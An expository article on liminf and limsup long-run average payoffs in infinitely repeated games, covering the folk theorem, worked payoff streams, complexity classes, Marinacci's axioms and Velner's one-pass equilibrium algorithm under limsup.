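# Limit-average, liminf and limsup payoffs in infinitely repeated games, and how the choice changes the difficulty of finding equilibria

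## Repeated games and averages that never settle

In a repeated game, the same players face the same decision again and again, and each can take into account what the others did before. Economists use repeated games to study price wars, cartels, treaties and other long relationships. If the game has no last round, each player receives an endless stream of payoffs, and defining the player's utility requires a rule that turns this stream into a single number. The most common rule is the long-run average.

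A long-run average does not always exist, because the running average may rise and fall forever without approaching any value. The player's payoff can then be defined as the lowest value the average keeps returning close to (the lower limit, or liminf) or the highest (the upper limit, or limsup). The choice affects which payoffs are possible and how hard it is to compute equilibria. In *The Complexity of Infinitely Repeated Alternating Move Games*, Velner (2012) pointed out a family of games in which the best equilibrium is easy to find under limsup, but finding it under liminf is as hard as what was then a long-standing open problem in computer science.

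### Stage games, strategies and equilibria

The stage game is the game that the players play in each round. It consists of a set of players, a finite set of actions for each player, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions. In the best-known example, the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players either cooperates or defects. The payoffs below come from Pommey's course slides, *Game Theory*, with Row's payoff first in each cell.

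| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Against a cooperator it gives 5 instead of 3, and against a defector it gives 1 instead of 0. But both players prefer mutual cooperation, which gives them 3 each, to mutual defection, which gives them 1 each.

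To build the repeated game, Sorin (1992), in *Repeated Games with Complete Information*, has all players choose an action at the same moment, lets everyone see the choices, and then starts the next round. A history is the finite list of everything the players have done so far. A play is an infinite list, covering every round. A strategy is a complete plan: for each possible history, it specifies the player's next action, or the probabilities with which the player picks among actions. "Cooperate until the other player defects, then defect for ever" is a strategy. If no one randomises, one strategy per player determines the whole play. (In alternating-move games, which Velner studies, the players take turns instead of choosing together.)

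A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategies, one per player, such that no player can get more by switching strategy while the others keep theirs. When the Prisoner's Dilemma is played once, the only equilibrium is mutual defection.

Repeating the game a known number of times does not help the players cooperate. *Equilibrium in Supergames with the Overtaking Criterion* (Rubinstein, 1979) gives the standard reason. No threat is possible in the last round because no future remains, so the players treat it as a single game and defect. Threats made in the round before are then empty, so they defect there too, and so on back to round one. Sorin's chapter proves, for a Prisoner's Dilemma with 4 in place of 5, that 1 each is the only equilibrium payoff however many rounds there are, and the proof also covers the table above. Rubinstein concedes that an infinite horizon is unrealistic but considers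 it a reasonable approximation, because it has no last round from which this argument could start.

With infinitely many rounds, players cannot simply add up their payoffs. One solution is to discount, giving each round slightly less weight than the one before, so that the total is always finite and the choice between liminf and limsup never arises. But the results can then depend on the exact discount factor, which, as Sorin notes, the players have to know precisely. The long-run average gives every round the same weight. Its drawback, in Rubinstein's view, is that it ignores any finite stretch of time. A player who earns nothing for a million rounds and 3 in every later round has the same long-run average as one who earns 3 from the start.

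### A stream whose average has no limit

Write x₁, x₂, x₃, … for one player's payoffs in successive rounds. The running average after T rounds is

A_T = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_T) / T,

and the limit-average payoff is the limit of A_T as T grows, if there is one. Often there is. Suppose both players cooperate in odd rounds, and in even rounds Row defects while Column cooperates. Row's payoffs are 3, 5, 3, 5, … and the running average tends to 4. Column's are 3, 0, 3, 0, … and the running average tends to 1.5. The same goes for any play that players with finite memory produce.

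To get an average without a limit, the players need stretches of play that keep getting longer. Let Column defect in every round. Row defects for 2 rounds, cooperates for 4, defects for 8, cooperates for 16, and so on. Row then earns 1 in each round of mutual defection and 0 in each round of cooperating alone, in alternating blocks of length 2, 4, 8, 16, …

| Block just finished | Rounds so far | Total payoff | Running average |
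|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ones | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 zeros | 6 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 8 ones | 14 | 10 | 0.714 |
| 16 zeros | 30 | 10 | 1/3 |
| 32 ones | 62 | 42 | 0.677 |
| 64 zeros | 126 | 42 | 1/3 |

The pattern in the last column continues for ever, and summing two geometric series proves it. After k blocks of ones and k blocks of zeros, the number of ones is

2 + 8 + 32 + … + 2^(2k−1) = 2(4^k − 1)/3,

and the number of rounds is

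2 + 4 + 8 + … + 2^(2k) = 2(4^k − 1).

The ratio is exactly 1/3 for every k. Just before the last block of zeros began, the total payoff was the same, but only 4^k − 2 rounds had passed, so the running average was 2(4^k − 1) / (3(4^k − 2)). This falls towards 2/3 as k grows. The average rises during a block of ones and falls during a block of zeros, so its extremes come at the ends of the blocks, and in the long run it swings between 1/3 and 2/3.

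The factor 2 affects only the size of the swing. Suppose the blocks have lengths r, r², r³, … for any whole number r ≥ 2. After k blocks of each kind, the player has r(r^(2k) − 1)/(r² − 1) ones in r(r^(2k) − 1)/(r − 1) rounds, so the average is exactly 1/(r + 1). At the end of the preceding block of ones, the average was (r^(2k) − 1) / ((r + 1)(r^(2k−1) − 1)), which tends to r/(r + 1) as k grows. With r = 9 the average swings between 0.1 and 0.9, and with r = 99 between 0.01 and 0.99.

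The average keeps swinging because each new block makes up a roughly constant share of all the rounds so far, about half when r = 2. If the blocks grew more slowly, with lengths 1, 2, 3, 4, …, each block would be a smaller and smaller share of the history and the average would settle at 1/2. Round T can change the average by at most 1/T, so late in the game the average moves slowly from one extreme to the other, each time passing very close to every value in between.

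### Liminf and limsup

The two limits have the following formal definitions:

liminf A_T = lim (N → ∞) of inf { A_T : T ≥ N }

limsup A_T = lim (N → ∞) of sup { A_T : T ≥ N }

Here inf is the greatest lower bound of a set of numbers and sup is the least upper bound. The liminf is the limit, as N grows, of the inf of the running averages after the first N, and the limsup is the limit of their sup. As N grows, the inf never falls and the sup never rises, so both limits exist when stage payoffs are bounded, as they always are in a finite stage game. For the doubling-block stream, the liminf is 1/3 and the limsup is 2/3.

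The liminf is the highest level v such that, for any positive margin, the running average is above v minus the margin in every round from some point on. The limsup is the highest level v such that, for any positive margin, the running average is above v minus the margin in infinitely many rounds. In the doubling-block stream, the running average keeps rising above 0.5 but never stays there, so 0.5 lies above the liminf and below the limsup. The liminf is never greater than the limsup, and the two are equal exactly when the running average has a limit. Velner uses the limit when there is one and the liminf otherwise, which is the same as using the liminf throughout.

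Changing the sign of every payoff swaps the two notions:

limsup(−x) = −liminf(x).

Multiplying payoffs by −1 reverses their order, so the limsup of the negated averages is minus the liminf of the original averages. For example, if the doubling-block stream records costs instead of gains, its running average swings between −2/3 and −1/3. Its limsup is −1/3, while the liminf of the original stream's averages is 1/3.

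The identity matters most in zero-sum games, because a game can be zero-sum in every round without being zero-sum overall. Suppose Row receives the doubling-block stream and Column receives its negative. If both players use the liminf, Row's utility is 1/3 and Column's is −2/3, which sum to −1/3. If both use the limsup, their utilities sum to +1/3. The sum is zero only if one player uses the liminf and the other the limsup.

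When play is randomised, one can also choose whether to take the expected value before or after the limit, as Sorin observes. Suppose a fair coin, tossed before round one, decides whether the player receives the doubling-block stream or the same stream with ones and zeros exchanged. The expected payoff in every round is 1/2, so the expected running average and its liminf are also 1/2. But the actual stream has a liminf of 1/3 whichever way the coin falls, so taking the expectation after the limit gives 1/3. Velner takes the expectation before the limit.

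Whether a deviation is profitable can also depend on the choice between liminf and limsup. Suppose a player gets a steady 1/2 by following the agreed strategy and would get the doubling-block stream by deviating. The deviation lowers the player's payoff to 1/3 under liminf but raises it to 2/3 under limsup. Sorin defines two kinds of equilibrium, both of which require the average payoffs under the agreed strategies to converge. In a lower equilibrium, no deviation gives the deviating player a liminf above that limit. An upper equilibrium requires the same of the limsup, which is a stricter condition.

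### The folk theorem

Two notions describe which payoffs an equilibrium can give. The first is a player's punishment value, the most the player can secure when all the others try to minimize that player's payoff. Formally, it is the minimum, over the other players' actions, of the player's best-reply payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 1 for each player, because Column's harshest action is to defect and Row's best reply is to defect as well.

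The punishment value can depend on whether the punishers may randomise. In a game where a player gets 1 for matching an opponent's coin and 0 otherwise, the punishment value is 1 if the opponent has to choose heads or tails, because the player's best reply always matches, but 1/2 if the opponent can toss the coin.

A feasible payoff vector lists one payoff per player and is a weighted average of the payoff vectors of the stage game's outcomes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, (4, 1.5) is feasible because it is halfway between (3, 3) and (5, 0). Players can reach such a vector by cycling through the outcomes in the right proportions. If the weights are irrational, no single cycle gives the exact proportions, but the players can use a sequence of increasingly accurate cycles.

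By the folk theorem for long-run averages, the payoff vectors of the Nash equilibria are then exactly the feasible vectors that give every player at least their punishment value. It is called a folk theorem because game theorists knew the result in the 1950s, before anyone had published it.

Half of the proof is short. No equilibrium can give a player less than the punishment value, because that player could switch to a best reply to the others' play in every round and get at least that much.

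The other half uses a plan, which is a play whose averages are the desired payoffs, and a threat that if any player departs from it, all the others will punish that player permanently. Take the plan in which Row defects in every even round while Column always cooperates, which gives (4, 1.5). Column could defect in round one for a payoff of 5, but Row would then defect forever, and the best Column could do is defect too, for 1 a round. After T rounds Column's running average is at most (5 + T − 1)/T = 1 + 4/T. The one-off gain has no effect in the limit, so the average tends to 1, which is less than the 1.5 Column gets by following the plan.

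The threat stops working when the plan gives a player an average of less than 1. If the players mix (3, 3) and (5, 0), Column needs (3, 3) in at least a third of the rounds to average 1. Row's highest payoff in any equilibrium where the averages settle is therefore 13/3, or about 4.33. Many equilibria give Row less than this, from mutual defection up to (3, 3), which is optimal in the sense that no other equilibrium gives the players a larger sum.

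Punishment caps what a deviator can earn from then on, so it limits both the limsup and the liminf of the deviator's running average. Sorin's proof establishes the limsup bound, which makes the threat effective under either rule. The choice between liminf and limsup therefore makes no difference to the folk theorem as long as the running average payoffs converge under the agreed play. It matters when the players may agree on a play whose averages never converge.

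Permanent punishment may hurt the punishers too, so they might prefer not to carry it out. Sorin (2023), writing about Robert Aumann's work, reports that Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and independently Rubinstein, proved a version of the folk theorem in which the strategies must form an equilibrium after every possible history, so that all threats are credible. The set of equilibrium payoffs stays the same. The lecture notes *Repeated Games* sketch the construction for payoffs strictly above the punishment values. The other players punish just long enough to cancel the deviator's gain, and then everyone returns to the original cycle. A punishment of finite length does not change a long-run average, so it does not lower the punishers' payoffs.

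### Terms for how hard a problem is

The folk theorem describes the equilibrium payoffs but does not give a fast way to compute them. Finding an equilibrium requires computing the punishment values, and finding an optimal one also requires searching the feasible payoff vectors for the largest sum. Computer scientists measure the difficulty of such tasks by how the running time grows with the input length n.

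An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time is at most some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, uses the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying all the groups, but checking a proposed list of 300 names takes only 44,850 look-ups, one for each pair.

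coNP is the mirror image of NP: every "no" has a short proof. NP ∩ coNP contains the problems for which both answers have one. An example is whether a given number has a prime factor smaller than some bound, since the full list of prime factors settles the question either way.

A reduction is a fast translation of one problem into another, where solving the second answers the first. If problem A reduces to problem B, then A is no harder than B, apart from the time the translation takes. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it, which makes it as hard as anything in the class. The Facebook problem, in its general form, is NP-complete. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would give one for every problem in NP.

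Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists (P ≠ NP), but as of early December 2026 nobody has proved it. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence at 96%. He also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had refuted a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so older hardness results that rely on it have lost that support. Researchers usually take membership in NP ∩ coNP as a sign that a problem is not NP-complete, because an NP-complete problem in coNP would imply NP = coNP, which few of them expect.

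Quasipolynomial time lies between polynomial and exponential time. A quasipolynomial algorithm takes at most 2^((log n)^c) steps for some constant c. For n = 1,024, n³ is about a billion, 2^((log n)²) is about 10^30 (with logarithms to base 2), and 2^n has more than 300 digits. A pseudo-polynomial algorithm runs in time polynomial in n and in the magnitude of the numbers in the input. It is fast when those numbers are small, but a 100-digit number can make it impractically slow while adding only 100 symbols to the input.

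An FPTAS (fully polynomial-time approximation scheme) is an algorithm that finds an approximate answer to within any chosen error ε, in time polynomial in n and 1/ε. For games, the approximate answer is often an ε-equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by deviating. An FPTAS is efficient for an error of one per cent, but not necessarily for an exact answer. If the error has to be as small as 2^(−n), then 1/ε is 2^n, and the bound on the running time becomes exponential.

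## The case for liminf: count only what a player can rely on

If a player's liminf payoff is c, then for any ε > 0 their running average eventually stays above c − ε. This makes c the largest payoff the player can rely on in the long run.

Fortnow and Whang use the definition this way in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, which studies players with limited computing power, such as those whose strategies a finite-state machine can carry out. They measure how many rounds a strategy needs before its running average stays above its payoff minus ε. The average may exceed the payoff by any amount.

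### A guarantee from some round on

One of Fortnow and Whang's proofs uses a recurring punishment to limit a player's liminf payoff. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma that pays 4 for defecting against a cooperator and 1 each for mutual defection. The opponent plays in phases, with phase m lasting 2^m rounds, and either cooperates or defects throughout each phase. Any player who follows a computer program will meet infinitely many phases of defection, and gets at most 1 per round in each. Each phase is longer than all the earlier ones together, so the player's average at the end of a defection phase is at most (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5. Since this happens infinitely often, the liminf is also at most 2.5.

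The limsup can be much higher. After g phases without punishment, the average can return to about 4 − 1.5/2^g, so the limsup can be 4 if the gaps between punishments keep growing. This player's average is sometimes close to 4, but the player cannot count on it staying there.

The guarantee puts no limit on how long the player may have to wait for good payoffs. Fortnow and Whang also construct an opponent, a machine with n states, that defects until the player makes a particular sequence of n − 1 moves. It then cooperates for as long as the player defects, so a player who finds the sequence can have a liminf payoff of 4. But there are 2^(n−1) possible sequences, and whatever search method the player uses, some sequence will not come up in the first 2^(n−1) rounds. If the opponent requires that sequence, the player gets at most 1 in each of those rounds. For n = 31 that means more than a billion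 poor rounds, which do not lower the liminf.

A stochastic game is a repeated game with several states, where the current state determines the stage payoffs and the players' actions affect which state comes next. In *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, Neyman (2026) distinguishes two approaches to long-run payoffs in these games. In the undiscounted approach, a player tries to maximize a particular long-run average, such as the liminf or the limsup. In the uniform approach, the player looks for one strategy that does well in every sufficiently long finite game.

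Jean-François Mertens and Neyman showed in 1981 that, in two-player zero-sum games with finitely many states and actions, a single strategy can guarantee a player close to the game's value under several criteria at once. For every ε, each player has a strategy that comes within ε of the value in the expected liminf, in all long enough finite games, and in all discounted games with patient enough players. The necessary length depends on ε but not on what the opponent does, as Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman (2025) state in their definition of the value in *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory*.

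The Big Match, which Gillette introduced in 1957, shows how demanding this is. In each round Column chooses 0 or 1 and Row tries to predict the choice, getting 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. The first time Row predicts 1, Row's payoff is fixed at that round's value forever.

If Row always predicts 0, Column can choose 1 forever and Row gets 0. If Row predicts 1 with the same positive probability in every round, Column can choose 0 forever. Row will eventually predict 1, be wrong, and get 0 from then on. Row can still guarantee almost 1/2 by making the predictions depend on Column's past choices.

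Less is known about games that are not zero-sum. According to Neyman, Nicolas Vieille proved in 2000 that every finite two-player stochastic game has a payoff vector that approximate equilibria achieve whenever the game is long enough. The question was still open for three or more players in July 2026.

### Liminf payoffs never add up to more than the game allows

The guarantees to different players eventually hold at the same time. If Row's average stays above 2 − ε from round 1,000 on and Column's stays above 1 − ε from round 5,000 on, then both hold from round 5,000 on, and the sum of the two averages stays above 3 − 2ε.

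Let A_T be the list of all players' average payoffs over the first T rounds, and A_T(i) the entry for player i. A_T is a weighted average of the stage game's payoff vectors, where the weight of each outcome is its share of the first T rounds, so A_T is a feasible payoff vector. The feasible set is closed and bounded because the stage game has finitely many outcomes. By the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem, we can therefore pick rounds T₁ < T₂ < T₃ < … at which the averages converge to some feasible vector a.

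For every player i and every ε > 0, A_T(i) is at least the player's liminf payoff minus ε at all late dates, including the late ones among T₁, T₂, T₃, … Hence

a_i ≥ liminf A_T(i) for every player i.

Adding these inequalities shows that the liminf payoffs sum to at most the sum of the entries of a, which is at most the largest total payoff in any outcome of the stage game. The proof does not work for limsup because different players' averages may peak at different dates, and limsup payoffs can lie outside the feasible set.

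A liminf payoff vector may be infeasible, but only because it is too low. Suppose one of two players takes a prize of 1 in each round. Row takes it in the doubling-block pattern, and Column takes it in all other rounds. Each player's liminf is 1/3. No weighted average of (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives (1/3, 1/3), since the entries of any such average sum to 1. But along some sequence of dates, the players' average payoffs converge to (1/2, 1/2), which is feasible and better for both.

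The players could also reach the payoff vector a directly, with a play whose averages converge to it. If the original play was an equilibrium, it gave every player at least their punishment value. Every player gets at least as much from a, so by the folk theorem the new play, backed by the same threats, is also an equilibrium. Under liminf, therefore, an equilibrium whose averages never converge cannot improve on the best equilibrium whose averages do.

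Liminf is a cautious way to extend the limit-average payoff to plays whose average has no limit. Aaron Roth and colleagues, whose work on alternating-move games Velner builds on, left a player's utility undefined in that case. Velner notes that the results for liminf also hold under their definition.

### A zero-sum game stops being zero-sum

One objection to liminf is that it is not additive, so a game that is zero-sum in every round need not be zero-sum overall. If Row receives +1 and −1 in alternating blocks that double in length, and Column receives the opposite, both players get −1/3 under liminf and +1/3 under limsup. Their combined payoff is zero in every round, so its liminf is 0, but their separate liminf utilities sum to −2/3.

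For any two streams x and y, liminf averages satisfy

liminf (x + y) ≥ liminf x + liminf y,

again because the two guarantees hold together from some date on. The two sides are equal if at least one of the averages converges.

The objection has less force in equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, Row wins 1 from Column if their coins match and loses 1 otherwise. Either player can secure an average of 0 by tossing a fair coin in every round, so a play that gives both of them −1/3 is not an equilibrium. If a zero-sum game has value v, Row gets at least v in equilibrium and Column at least −v. Under liminf their utilities cannot sum to more than 0, so they must be exactly v and −v. Under limsup the sum can exceed 0, and the doubling-block play in Matching Pennies can be an equilibrium in which both players get a positive payoff.

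Another way to deal with the problem is to use different rules for the two players. *Stochastic Limit-Average Games are in EXPTIME* (Chatterjee, Majumdar and Henzinger, 2008) gives Row the liminf of Row's average payoff and Column the limsup of the negated average, which keeps the game zero-sum. The asymmetry does not affect the game's value v. By the theorem of Mertens and Neyman, Row can keep the expected liminf of Row's average above v − ε, and Column can keep its expected limsup below v + ε. When both do so, the expected gap between limsup and liminf is at most 2ε, so the average nearly converges.

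### Expected liminf and the liminf of expectations

Another objection is that the payoff from random play depends on whether the expectation or the liminf is taken first. Suppose a fair coin decides between the doubling-block stream and its complement. Velner's definition takes the expectation first and gives 1/2. Gillette's rule for stochastic games, which Chatterjee and colleagues also use, takes the liminf of each play first and gives 1/3.

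Gillette's order never gives a higher number:

E[liminf A_T] ≤ liminf E[A_T].

To see why, fix a round N. In each play, the average at any round from N on is at least the infimum of all the averages from N on, so the expected average at that round is at least the expected infimum. Letting N grow gives the inequality, which is a case of Fatou's lemma.

The gap between the expected liminf and the expected limsup can be as large as the payoffs allow. Venel and Ziliotto (2020), in *History-dependent evaluations in POMDPs*, describe a decision-maker who observes nothing and faces two states, one paying 0 and the other 1. A fair coin picks the initial state, and at each stage the decision-maker either stays or switches. Suppose they switch only at the end of each stretch, with the nth stretch lasting 2^(n²) stages. Each stretch is so much longer than everything before it that the running average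 keeps swinging between almost 0 and almost 1. The expected average is 1/2 at every stage, but the expected liminf is 0 and the expected limsup is 1.

Gillette's order fits the idea of a reliable payoff better. In the coin example, a player can't rely on 1/2 in a single play, because the average drops back towards 1/3 whichever way the coin lands. Someone who holds a small share in many independent copies of the game could rely on 1/2, though.

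Oddly, Velner's order also lets a player gain by randomizing between two equally good actions. Suppose Column alone decides whether Row gets 1 or 0 in each round. If Row's first action is X, Column then follows the doubling-block pattern, and if it is Y, the complementary pattern. Either action gives Row a liminf of 1/3, but if Row tosses a coin to choose between them, the payoff under Velner's definition is 1/2.

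In ordinary expected-utility theory, a mixture of two strategies is never better than the better of the two, so one can usually check for an equilibrium by looking only at deviations without randomness. That check is enough under Gillette's order but not under Velner's.

For the best equilibrium, however, the order does not matter. Velner proves that players can replace any mixed strategies with pure ones that give the same utilities. The proof starts from a single round after which every player's expected average is at least their utility minus a small δ. Only finitely many histories are possible up to that round. Velner cuts each one down to a cycle and joins the cycles into one long loop whose average is close to or above the expected average for every player. Repeating better and better loops gives a deterministic play that is at least as good for everyone.

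By Fatou's lemma, this play is also at least as good as the original mixture under Gillette's order. The punishments still work because they bound a deviator's expected average, and therefore the expected liminf. So the largest sum of utilities in equilibrium is the same under both definitions.

Venel and Ziliotto report a similar agreement for a single decision-maker with finitely many states, actions and signals. The best value is the same whether the expectation or the liminf is taken first, and it equals the limit of the best values in longer and longer finite problems. They informally call a decision-maker who uses the liminf pessimistic about the length of the game. The expected limsup can give a higher value. In their example it is 1, although every strategy has an expected average of 1/2 in every finite problem. If the decision-maker can observe the payoffs, the limsup value also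 equals the limit of the finite problems' best values.

### Axioms for patience

Economists have also asked which principles would lead a patient person to use the liminf. Marinacci (1998), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Complete Patience and Time Invariance*, calls the liminf the standard criterion for undiscounted payoffs but also "a rather crude alternative" to the limit, and notes that nobody had derived it from assumptions about preferences.

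In Marinacci's framework, an act f assigns a lottery over consequences to every date t. We write f ≿ g if the agent finds f at least as good as g, f ≻ g if the agent finds f strictly better, and f ~ g if the agent finds them equally good. The mixture αf + (1−α)g uses f's lottery with probability α and g's with probability 1−α at each date. All acts are bounded. The main axioms are as follows.

| Axiom | Statement |
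|---|---|
| A.1 Weak order | The agent can compare any two acts, and the ranking is transitive. |
| A.2 Monotonicity | If f(t) ≿ g(t) at every date t, then f ≿ g. |
| A.3 Continuity | If f ≻ g ≻ h, there are α and β between 0 and 1 with αf + (1−α)h ≻ g ≻ βf + (1−β)h. |
| A.4 Nondegeneracy | There are acts f and g with f ≻ g. |
| A.5 Certainty independence | For every constant act c and 0 < α < 1, f ≿ g if and only if αf + (1−α)c ≿ αg + (1−α)c. |
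| A.6 Intertemporal smoothing | If f ~ g, then αf + (1−α)g ≿ f for all 0 < α < 1. |
| A.8 Time invariance independence | For every set of dates A there is an act f_A, with a better lottery on A and a worse one elsewhere, such that ½f_A + ½f_B ~ ½f_A^k + ½f_B for all k ≥ 1. Here f_B has the two lotteries swapped, and f_A^k is f_A without its first k dates. |
| A.10 Cardinal patience | Suppose that for every lottery p, the dates with f(t) ≿ p have a long-run frequency. Then any reordering of the dates that preserves all these frequencies gives an act equally good as f. |

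(A.7 is a stronger version of A.5. A.9 allows every reordering of the dates, so the agent would be indifferent between a payment at every second date and the same payment at every fourth date. Marinacci rejects it for this reason.)

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that an agent satisfies axioms A.1 to A.6 exactly when it values each act by its minimum weighted average utility over some set of weightings of the dates. A.8 restricts the set to weightings that do not change when all the dates shift by one. A.10 then ties the weightings to long-run frequencies.

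Marinacci also adds a technical condition called regularity, and assumes that the agent uses every weighting that the axioms allow. The result is not the liminf but a rule that Marinacci calls the Polya Index:

P(x) = lim (ε → 0) of liminf (T → ∞) of (1/(εT)) × the sum of u(x_t) from t = (1−ε)T to T.

This payoff takes the average over only the most recent fraction ε of the history, finds the liminf of that average as the history grows, and then lets ε shrink to 0. It equals the limit-average payoff when that exists, but can be lower than the liminf payoff when it does not. The doubling-block stream has a liminf payoff of 1/3, but its payoff here is 0, because at the end of a long block of zeros the last tenth of the history is all zeros.

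The liminf satisfies all the axioms in the table, but they do not single it out. Marinacci shows that the liminf, like the Polya Index, is a minimum over weightings, but over a strictly smaller set. Marinacci could not identify the additional axiom that would lead to this smaller set.

They are more informative about the choice between liminf and limsup, which depends on A.6. Marinacci points out that the opposite axiom, under which the agent never prefers the smoothed act, gives corresponding results with limsup in place of liminf. An even mixture of the doubling-block stream and its complement is worth 1/2 at every date. The mixture is therefore better than either stream under liminf, which values each at 1/3, and worse under limsup, which values each at 2/3. The preference for smoothing also makes liminf non-additive, so anyone who defends liminf by appeal to A.6 has to accept that a zero-sum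 game may not stay zero-sum.

Discounting gives another argument for liminf. *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* (Nakamura, 2025) shows that as the discount factor approaches 1, the discounted average can only fluctuate between the liminf and the limsup of the running averages. So, for any ε > 0, a player with a liminf payoff of c gets a discounted average of at least c − ε for all discount factors close enough to 1. The discounted average can also be well above this bound. In the doubling-block stream, it stays within 0.003 of 1/2 for a very patient player, while the liminf is 1/3.

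## The case for limsup, and why it makes equilibria easy to find

A player's running average may not stay near their limsup payoff, but it always returns close to it after any bad stretch.

### A level the player keeps regaining

*Gambling Problems with a Limit Inferior Payoff* compares the two limits using a goal that a gambler either meets or misses at each step. The limsup payoff is 1 if the gambler meets the goal infinitely often, while the liminf payoff is 1 only if the gambler misses it finitely many times. Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage used the limsup in their theory of gambling. The limsup suits goals that a player wants to reach repeatedly, such as making new discoveries, while the liminf suits goals where every failure does harm, such as keeping a power grid running.

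Flesch, Predtetchinski and Sudderth (2018), in *Simplifying optimal strategies in limsup and liminf stochastic games*, describe limsup as an evaluation by "peak performances". They prove that in two-player zero-sum stochastic games, a player who has an optimal strategy under limsup also has one that depends only on the current state. Their result for liminf is weaker because it assumes that the player has a strategy that is optimal after every history, and the simpler strategy they derive still depends on the previous state and actions.

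In these results, the limits are taken over the stage payoffs rather than running averages, which makes the two rules differ much more. In the Big Match, where Row tries to predict Column's choice and the first prediction of 1 fixes the payoff forever, Row can guarantee almost 1 under this limsup rule. Row predicts 1 with a small probability that shrinks each time Column chooses 0, so the chance of ever predicting 1 wrongly is at most ε. If Column chooses 0 infinitely often, Row is right infinitely often by predicting 0. If Column stops choosing 0, the probability stops shrinking, and Row eventually predicts 1 correctly.

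Under the same kind of liminf, Row can guarantee nothing, because Column can choose 1 with probability ε in every round. If Row always predicts 0, it is wrong infinitely often. If Row ever predicts 1, that prediction is right with probability ε. With running averages, the value of the game is 1/2 under both liminf and limsup.

### The opponent of a liminf player

In a zero-sum game, if one player uses liminf, the other must use limsup. If Row maximizes the liminf of its payoffs, Column minimizes it, which by the sign identity means maximizing the limsup of Column's own payoffs. Flesch and colleagues point this out for stage payoffs, and it also holds for running averages.

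Anyone who uses liminf for a cautious player in a zero-sum game therefore already accepts limsup for the opponent. But this argument supports limsup for only one player, and Velner's shortcut, described below, requires it for every player.

### Judging deviations by their peaks

Another argument for limsup is that its equilibria are more stable. A player who leaves a steady 1/2 for the doubling-block stream does not gain under liminf, but at infinitely many dates their average payoff is ahead by almost 1/6. If they expect the game to stop near one of those dates, they have a reason to deviate. A limsup equilibrium removes that reason, because for any ε > 0, any given deviation eventually stops putting the player ahead by more than ε.

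Sorin also defines a uniform equilibrium, which is stricter still. For every ε there must be a length, the same for all deviations, such that no deviation gains more than ε in any longer finite game.

When the players see one another's actions, all these tests allow the same payoffs, by the folk theorem. They can allow different payoffs when the players see less. Lehrer's *Two-Player Repeated Games with Nonobservable Actions and Observable Payoffs* studies games where each player learns their own payoff after each round but not necessarily what the other player did. *Correlated equilibria in two-player repeated games with nonobservable actions* (1992) shows that when the players can also coordinate through outside signals, the limsup and uniform tests allow the same payoffs, and the liminf test in general allows more. No uniform equilibrium can reach the additional payoffs, which is a good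 reason to judge deviations by limsup.

This does not justify using limsup for the agreed play as well. Sorin requires the averages under the agreed strategies to converge, so the payoffs in an upper equilibrium are always feasible. Velner considers players who value every play by its limsup, including the agreed one. Finding the best equilibrium then becomes almost trivial.

### One pass over the payoff table

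Velner describes the method in a brief remark about alternating-move games. Written out as an algorithm for k players, it has three steps:

1. Read through the payoff table once and note, for each player i, a cell that gives player i their highest payoff, M_i.
2. Divide the game into blocks. In the first block, all the players choose the actions of player 1's best cell. In the second they choose those of player 2's best cell, and so on. After player k's block, they start again with player 1.
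3. Make each block so much longer than all the earlier ones together that the earlier rounds hardly affect the running average.

Player i's running average at the end of each of their blocks approaches M_i as the cycles repeat, so their limsup payoff is M_i. No round gives player i more than M_i, so they cannot raise their limsup payoff above M_i by deviating, even by randomizing. The schedule is therefore an equilibrium, and it is optimal because every player gets their maximum.

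The schedule needs no threats, and the players do not have to watch one another as long as they all count the rounds. If they follow the schedule whatever has happened, it remains an equilibrium after every history, because a finite number of rounds does not change a limsup. A group of players cannot gain by deviating together, either.

In an alternating-move game, each player has to wait for their turn to switch to a new cell, so the full switch takes up to k rounds. Payoffs in those rounds may be poor, but their effect on the block's average shrinks to zero as the block gets longer. If the players move simultaneously, they switch immediately and the proof needs no adjustment. The construction therefore works in both kinds of game, for any number of players.

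The algorithm needs little computation. If k players have n actions each, the payoff table has n^k cells with k payoffs in each, and the algorithm reads every payoff once. Velner's motivating example is a market with five telecommunication providers that compete on price. If each provider can choose among ten prices, the table has 100,000 cells and 500,000 payoffs, which a computer can read in a fraction of a second.

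The algorithm doesn't need to compute the punishment values, which is the step that makes the same problem hard under liminf. It also finds an exact equilibrium in simultaneous-move games. Velner recalls that under the usual long-run average, no FPTAS can find even approximate equilibria of these games with three or more players unless P = PPAD. (PPAD is a class of search problems that includes finding a Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game, and few researchers expect it to equal P.)

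*Equilibria in Repeated Games with Countably Many Players and Tail-Measurable Payoffs* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and colleagues, 2021) proves a more general result for payoffs that stay the same when the actions in any finite number of rounds change, such as the limsup of the running average. Every repeated game with finite action sets and bounded payoffs of this kind has an ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0. In the equilibria the paper constructs, the players follow a fixed play that gives each of them at least their punishment value minus ε, and they threaten to punish anyone who departs from it.

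An exact equilibrium may not exist under such rules. In a one-player example, the payoff is the limsup frequency of some action, except that the payoff is 0 if the frequency is exactly 1. The player can get any payoff below 1 but not 1 itself, so no strategy is best. This cannot happen with the plain limsup, because a single play gives every player their maximum payoff.

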